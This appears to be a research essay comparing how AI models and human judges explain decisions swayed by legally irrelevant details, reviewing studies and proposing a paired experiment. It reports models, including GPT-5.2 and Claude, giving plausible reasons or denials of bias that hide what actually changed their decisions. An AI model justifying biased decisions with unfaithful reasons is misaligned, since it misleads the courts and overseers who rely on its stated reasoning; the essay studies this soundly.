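An extralegal influence is a difference between what a model decides with a legally irrelevant detail and what it decides without it. Each run includes only one version of the case, so its text doesn't show what the model would have decided in the other. Suppose a defendant's birthplace raises the probability of prison from 45% to 55%. A run that ends in prison may cite the fact that the burglary was planned, and one that ends in a suspended sentence may cite the defendant's clean record. Both facts are true, and either reason would look acceptable to a judge who read it alone.

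*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an example with GPT-5.2. The model had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and intervening, which would kill four women instead. It did nothing, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model intervened and killed the men. It had justified its first choice with a neutral principle that many people accept, and only the second run showed that it did not apply that principle consistently.

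The same paper uses explanations to predict what a model will do in related cases. Its results give some support to the favourable view of explanations in its title. About 7% of explanations from frontier models and 15% from two very small models led every predictor to the wrong answer. Explanations can therefore help predict most decisions and still conceal a bias in the few that depend on gender.

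Running a model repeatedly on one version of a case is no substitute for comparing two versions that differ only in the detail being tested. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) compared different chains of thought about the same defendant's risk of reoffending. In one example, two chains concluded that the risk was high, but only one relied on the defendant's race. Someone who read only the other chain would have seen no problem. But the mention of race doesn't prove that race changed the result, since the model reached the same result without citing it.

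The reliable approach is to run the versions with and without the detail separately and compare the decisions first, then the reasons. Asking the model whether it would have decided differently without the detail only produces more generated text, and Arcuschin and colleagues cite research by Mayne and colleagues in which models could not reliably say what smallest change would alter their decision. Showing the model both versions together changes the task, as it did in the mock sexual assault trial.

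A model that rarely acknowledges an influence may lack access to the information an accurate report would require, so a low acknowledgement rate does not show that the model is concealing the influence. In either case, a court cannot rely on the model's stated reasons to reveal bias.

### The objection that reasons are meant to justify

A lawyer could object that this test misunderstands legal reasons. An opinion is supposed to show that the law and the facts support the result, so that the parties can accept it or appeal, not to describe the psychology behind the decision. On this view, a model that was swayed by a defendant's birthplace should still leave it out, because a birthplace cannot justify a sentence. *Whether human judges' written reasons do better* is a separate question, but the objection applies to judges too.

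*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) cites a distinction between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its decision. The objection is right that a sound justification can be valuable without being faithful. A judge can check whether the cited facts are in the file and whether the cited law supports the sentence, regardless of what produced the text. So even if a model almost never mentions what moved its decision, that doesn't prove its opinion is bad.

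But if we accept the objection that an opinion should omit improper influences, we can't use stated reasons to check for bias. An opinion that mentions no improper influence would not be evidence that the decision was free of them. A court that wants this evidence has to get it from paired tests.

The objection also does not apply to denials. "Birthplace did not affect this sentence" is a claim about what caused the decision, and it can be false, whereas "birthplace cannot justify a longer sentence" is a statement about the law. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task about how far to trust people's reports. A model wrote that it "does not adjust reliability based on the participant's race, gender, or profession" and gave a Black male professor a score of 0.5. The same justification accompanied scores from 0.5 to 1.0, so it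 cannot explain why the model chose a particular score.

A justification must also hold for similar cases. If a debt-to-income ratio is a good reason to reject one applicant, it should count equally against another with the same finances. Claude's two loan decisions fail this test even if nobody expects the stated reasons to describe what caused the decisions. An appeals court would have trouble noticing such an inconsistency, because it normally sees only one of the two decisions.

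Even a true and legally correct reason can be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing broke two rules: its assets were too high and it owned a suitable home. A model attributed the rejection to the assets alone. This was correct, but the family would have been rejected again after reducing its assets. When other models checked whether such reasons were correct, they approved nearly all of them. A reviewer who checks only whether the legal reason given for a sentence is correct could likewise overlook a second influence.

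One possible remedy is to make the model base its decision on a justification it has already written. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* on models that compare summaries. The model first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. It then had to score and rank the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them. This markedly reduced the influence of misleading labels on both the rankings and the explanations.

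A court could similarly require a model to list the aggravating and mitigating facts, with page references, and then set a sentence from that list. The irrelevant detail could still influence which facts the model selects. Running this procedure on two versions of a file that differ only in that detail would show whether the lists differ, and so whether the bias enters before the model proposes a sentence.

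## Whether human judges' reasons mention what moved them

If judges' opinions also omit irrelevant details that influenced them, this omission is not unique to models. Few experiments can test whether judges do this, because most have them decide a case from a short vignette without giving reasons. In the war-crimes appeal experiment, however, the judges also had to briefly summarize their reasoning.

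### What the judges wrote in the war-crimes appeal

The judges upheld the conviction of Vuković, the unrepentant Serb, far more often than that of Horvat, the regretful Croat. The *Online Appendix* lists 32 entries for the judges' reasons. Two are blank, and in another the judge says only that there was not enough time. In the remaining 29, no judge gives the defendant's nationality, politics or regret as a reason for the decision.

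One judge who upheld Horvat's conviction does mention his regret, writing that he had failed to discipline officers or condemn the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". Spamann and Klöhn therefore slightly overstate their finding when they write in their abstract that the reasons do not mention the defendant's characteristics at all. But the judge dismissed the regret, so the passage is not an admission that it mattered.

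Twenty of the 29 judges mentioned the precedent, and ten of those followed it. The other ten usually declined to because they thought the earlier court's remark was not binding or was made in a different context. The table counts the judges who followed the precedent among those who mentioned it.

| Precedent in the file | Horvat's case | Vuković's case |
|---|---|---|
| *Šainović*, which supports conviction | 3 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
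| *Vasiljević*, which supports acquittal | 1 of 3 | 1 of 6 |

Every judge who discussed *Šainović* in Vuković's case followed it, while half of those who discussed it in Horvat's case avoided following it. Judges who relied on a precedent only when it suited them would produce this pattern. With 11 judges, though, chance alone would produce a split like this about one time in eight.

Two judges acquitted Horvat for a different reason. They accepted that the law did not require specific direction, which was the only question on appeal, and then found that his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. Nobody used this argument for Vuković, whose help was the same. Each opinion looks like ordinary legal reasoning when read alone.

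In three entries the reasons support the opposite of the recorded decision, and the researchers think the judges entered the decision by mistake. Counting these three according to their reasons narrows the gap between the defendants from about 45 to about 40 percentage points.

Each judge saw only one defendant, so we can't tell which decisions would have changed with a different defendant. The acknowledgement rate is zero regardless, because no judge admitted the influence. However, the gap corresponds to only about seven decisions. Even if judges admitted such an influence one time in ten, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing no admissions in seven decisions. The judges also gave short reasons, and might have said more in a full opinion.

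### Reasons from seven countries

*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) combined the American results with results from judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. Of the 299 judges, 290 gave reasons. The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's (p = 0.06). Because this total includes the American judges, whose gap was much larger, the gap among the other judges was smaller than nine points.

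Four coders recorded whether the reasons mentioned the statute, policy or precedent. The published comparison does not cover the defendant's character, so it does not show how often judges in this much larger sample mentioned sympathy.

The study shows that mentioning a factor is weak evidence of its influence. Among all judges, the conviction rate was six percentage points higher with the precedent that most favoured conviction than with the one that most favoured acquittal. Among judges who mentioned the precedent, the difference was 11 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

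Chinese judges showed the reverse pattern, because the precedent influenced them but most did not mention it. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) analysed 48 of them separately. When the precedent strongly favoured the defendant, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% with the other two precedents. Only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons. The software recorded that they spent 13% of their time reading the precedent and 4% reading statutes.

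China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, apart from a small set of official guiding cases. The judges were playing members of an international tribunal, but they may have written as they usually do. If so, many knew the precedent had influenced them and left it out because Chinese opinions do not cite precedent. In a 2004 survey that Liu and colleagues cite, 62% of 130 judges in Guangdong said earlier cases had little or no influence on their decisions.

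The Chinese result needs some caution. Precedent had a barely detectable effect across all seven countries, so its effect in China may be partly chance. The 29% is also a share of all the judges, not just those whose decision the precedent changed. Precedent is a legitimate legal consideration in many countries, so judges have less reason to hide its influence than to hide a dislike of the defendant.

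### How a bias becomes a legal argument

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, asked how judges justify decisions made under an improper influence. In one vignette, serving judges in China had to set a tenant's compensation after the landlord delayed the agreed move-in. They awarded more when the vignette described the landlord as having poor moral character, although the delay was the same.

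Liu and Li conclude that judges can use a range of legal techniques to rationalise a biased decision. In the tenant's case, for example, a judge who dislikes the landlord could find the delay less excusable or put a higher value on the inconvenience. Both findings would be proper grounds for a higher award. The landlord's character would influence the award through these findings without appearing in the opinion.

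This is a more serious problem than an omission. An appeals court could notice if a judge's reasons did not support the result, but there is no such gap to notice when the judge has found enough lawful reasons.

Writing reasons can still make a decision fairer. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports three experiments with Chinese judges. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by an irrelevant detail about the defendant than those who decided straight away. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from taking time rather than from writing. The bias became stronger when judges delegated the writing, as some do to law clerks.

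In a related study, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) found that judges who had to give written reasons kept more closely to legal rules instead of departing from them for the sake of justice. A duty to give reasons can therefore change decisions even if the reasons are a poor record of what influenced those decisions.

### Lawyers who did not notice the prosecutor's influence

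The judges in the war-crimes appeal may or may not have known that the defendant's character affected them. Anchoring studies give better evidence of influences that people fail to notice, because the researchers asked participants about those influences.

Englich describes a 2005 experiment in which defence lawyers read a rape case and the prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. When asked what strategy they had followed, the lawyers said, for example, that they had countered the prosecution's information or asked for the lowest possible sentence. None said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor's demand.

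These answers may all have been sincere. The lawyers were asked about their intentions, and a lawyer can aim for the lowest sentence a court might accept while the prosecutor's number changes what seems acceptable. Englich concludes that the influence was unintended and that the lawyers were unaware of it. The first conclusion is better supported, because the lawyers did not have to say whether the number had affected them.

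In the second half of the experiment, judges and prosecutors took the role of trial judge and saw the prosecutor's demand together with one of these defence recommendations. Their sentences also moved towards the prosecutor's demand, mainly through its effect on the defence lawyer's recommendation. A judge could therefore truthfully say that the sentence took account of the defence's proposal, without knowing that the prosecutor's demand had influenced it.

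In a later study by Englich and Rost, the defence made either three strong arguments or three weak ones. The participants could tell which were strong, but the quality of the arguments did not affect their sentences, while the prosecutor's demand did. An opinion that carefully assessed the defence's arguments would describe something the judge had thought about, but not what determined the length of the sentence.

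In the dice study, 79% of the junior lawyers called the number irrelevant to their decision and 21% called it relevant. Englich suggests that some of the 21% may have realised that the number had affected them. But a person can also call a number relevant because they think it ought to count, so the study doesn't show how many lawyers acknowledged being influenced.

### Can people report what caused a judgment?

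The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked for a cause, people give one that seems plausible, much as they would when explaining someone else's behaviour. In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but none named its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

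Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many such experiments test people unfairly. Each participant sees only one version of the varied detail, but the detail's effect is measured by comparing groups. Participants can describe their own thinking accurately and still have no way of knowing how another group decided. This objection is weaker against the stocking demonstration, where each shopper saw all four pairs.

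The objection applies well to the war-crimes appeal. A judge who read only about Horvat could not compare that decision with one about Vuković, just as a single run of a model contains only one version of the case. The judges' silence is therefore weak evidence that they lack self-knowledge in general. Readers of the opinion still won't find the influence mentioned, whether or not the judge could have known about it.

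Judges also seem to think highly of their own fairness. For their 2009 article on unconscious racial bias, Rachlinski, Johnson, Wistrich and Guthrie asked 36 judges at a conference how well they avoided racial prejudice compared with the other judges there. All but one placed themselves in the top half. In the second half of the 2005 experiment, experts in criminal law were more confident of their sentences than other participants, but a participant's confidence was unrelated to how strongly the prosecutor's demand affected them. So a judge's sincere claim to have ignored a number is not good evidence that they did.

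### What the human and model results have in common

The studies of judges, lawyers and models differ in what the researchers varied and in how they asked for an explanation.

| Who decided | Detail varied | Form of explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Defendant's character | Short written reasons | No admission in 29 sets of reasons |
| Chinese judges | Precedent | Short written reasons | 29% mentioned it |
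| German defence lawyers | Prosecutor's demand | Answer about strategy | None reported adapting to it |
| German junior lawyers | Number from dice | Yes-or-no question | 21% called it relevant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan applicant's religion | Chain of thought | 12.4% of responses mentioned it |

The last figure covers only applications where the decision changed with religion, while the human figures cover everyone who answered. The figures for the two groups of judges aren't directly comparable either, because only the American one concerns something the law tells judges to ignore. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank people and models by how open they are about what moved them.

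GPT-4o decided the same war-crimes appeal as the judges, but sympathy did not affect its decisions when Posner and Saran tested it, so there was no such influence for its opinions to mention. Comparing its reasons with the judges' on this point would make the model look more honest, when the difference was in how they decided the case.

### Whether judges' silence excuses the model's

One argument holds that a model's incomplete reasons are no objection to using it in court, because judges' reasons are incomplete too. The studies above support part of this argument, since judges and lawyers gave lawful, sensible explanations that left out a factor that had influenced their group's decisions. A critic who rejects a model only because its explanation may not reveal the real cause would also have to reject many human judges' opinions.

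The evidence that judges' written reasons omit an improper influence comes mainly from one case and about seven decisions, and it can't show that judges and models omit such influences equally often. Even if they did, their decisions might not be equally biased. If a detail changed 40% of judges' decisions and 2% of a model's, and the written reasons never mentioned it, the model's omissions would do far less harm. Another detail could affect the model more than the judges.

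The opposing argument is that courts can question, overrule and discipline judges, but cannot hold a model responsible. Of these safeguards, questioning is probably the weakest against unnoticed influences, since the defence lawyers' answers did not reveal the anchor. An appeals court can correct an excessive sentence without knowing what caused it, but it would have trouble detecting a bias that keeps sentences within the lawful range. Responsibility gives judges a reason to be careful and gives the parties someone to complain to.

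Courts can also point to these safeguards when a judge relies on a model, as long as the judge really makes the decision. Anyone with access to the model can also change one detail and run the case again, whereas a judge who has read about the defendant's regret can't decide the case afresh without that knowledge. For this test to work, someone must suspect the right detail and the developer must keep the same version of the model available. It also takes several runs to separate the detail's effect from chance.

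*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where judges first decide the case, a language model then writes the reasoning, and the judges revise it. Liu and Li expect this arrangement to remain typical. Because the model did not make the decision, and its only information about what moved the judge is what the judge enters, rerunning it would test only the justification.

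Liu's earlier finding that delegated writing strengthens bias is a reason for concern about this arrangement, though it may not apply, because the experiment was designed to resemble delegation to law clerks. A judge who revises a draft carefully may regain some of the benefit of writing it. But if the judge only approves the draft, a fluent model could supply the lawful reasons that Liu and Li found judges constructing for themselves.

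### An experiment with judges and models together

A direct comparison would give judges and models the same cases and ask both for reasons of the same length. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges tell us much about real courts, so students would not be adequate substitutes. The detail being tested would also have to influence both judges and models. The defendant's character in the war-crimes appeal did not influence GPT-4o, so researchers would need to try several other details in a pilot study.

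Suppose the decision is between prison and a suspended sentence, and half of the files include an irrelevant detail. Each judge sees one version of a case, so researchers can't identify the changed decisions and calculate the usual acknowledgement rate. They can still calculate a minimum for the share of decisions that the detail changed without an admission:

undisclosed influence ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − a

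Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of judges who choose prison with and without the detail, and a is the share of reasons that admit the detail's influence when the file includes it. If p₁ is 60%, p₂ is 45% and a is 3%, the detail changed at least 12% of decisions without an admission. The true share may be higher, because changes toward prison and away from it cancel out.

Researchers would calculate the same minimum for each model. With models, they could also run both versions of every case and count the pairs in which the outcome changed, which would show how far the minimum falls below the full figure.

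Coders would classify all the reasons as silence, mention, denial or admission without being told whether a judge or a model had written them. The style might reveal the source, so the coders should also guess who wrote each text. If they guessed well, the researchers would have to check whether recognizing the source had affected the coding.

Half of the participants would write their reasons before deciding and half afterwards, to test whether writing first reduces the bias in models as it did in judges. Participants would have to see any anchor before writing their reasons. In the seven-country study, the judges saw an example of a 10-, 25- or 40-year sentence only after submitting their reasons, so those reasons could not have mentioned it.

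After the last case, the researchers would ask every judge and model an open question about what had influenced the decisions, and then ask directly about the detail. This would test how much questioning adds to written reasons. If it drew more admissions from judges than from models, that would be evidence that judges can usefully be questioned.

Recruiting judges would be the main difficulty. With 200 decisions for each version, the difference between p₁ and p₂ would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A hundred judges could provide these 400 decisions if each decided four cases, though answers from the same judge are not fully independent.

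Other researchers could do part of the work without recruiting new judges, because Spamann and colleagues have published the 290 sets of reasons from seven countries, in English translation where necessary. Researchers could code these reasons for any reference to the defendant's nationality, politics or regret, and give the same files to current models.
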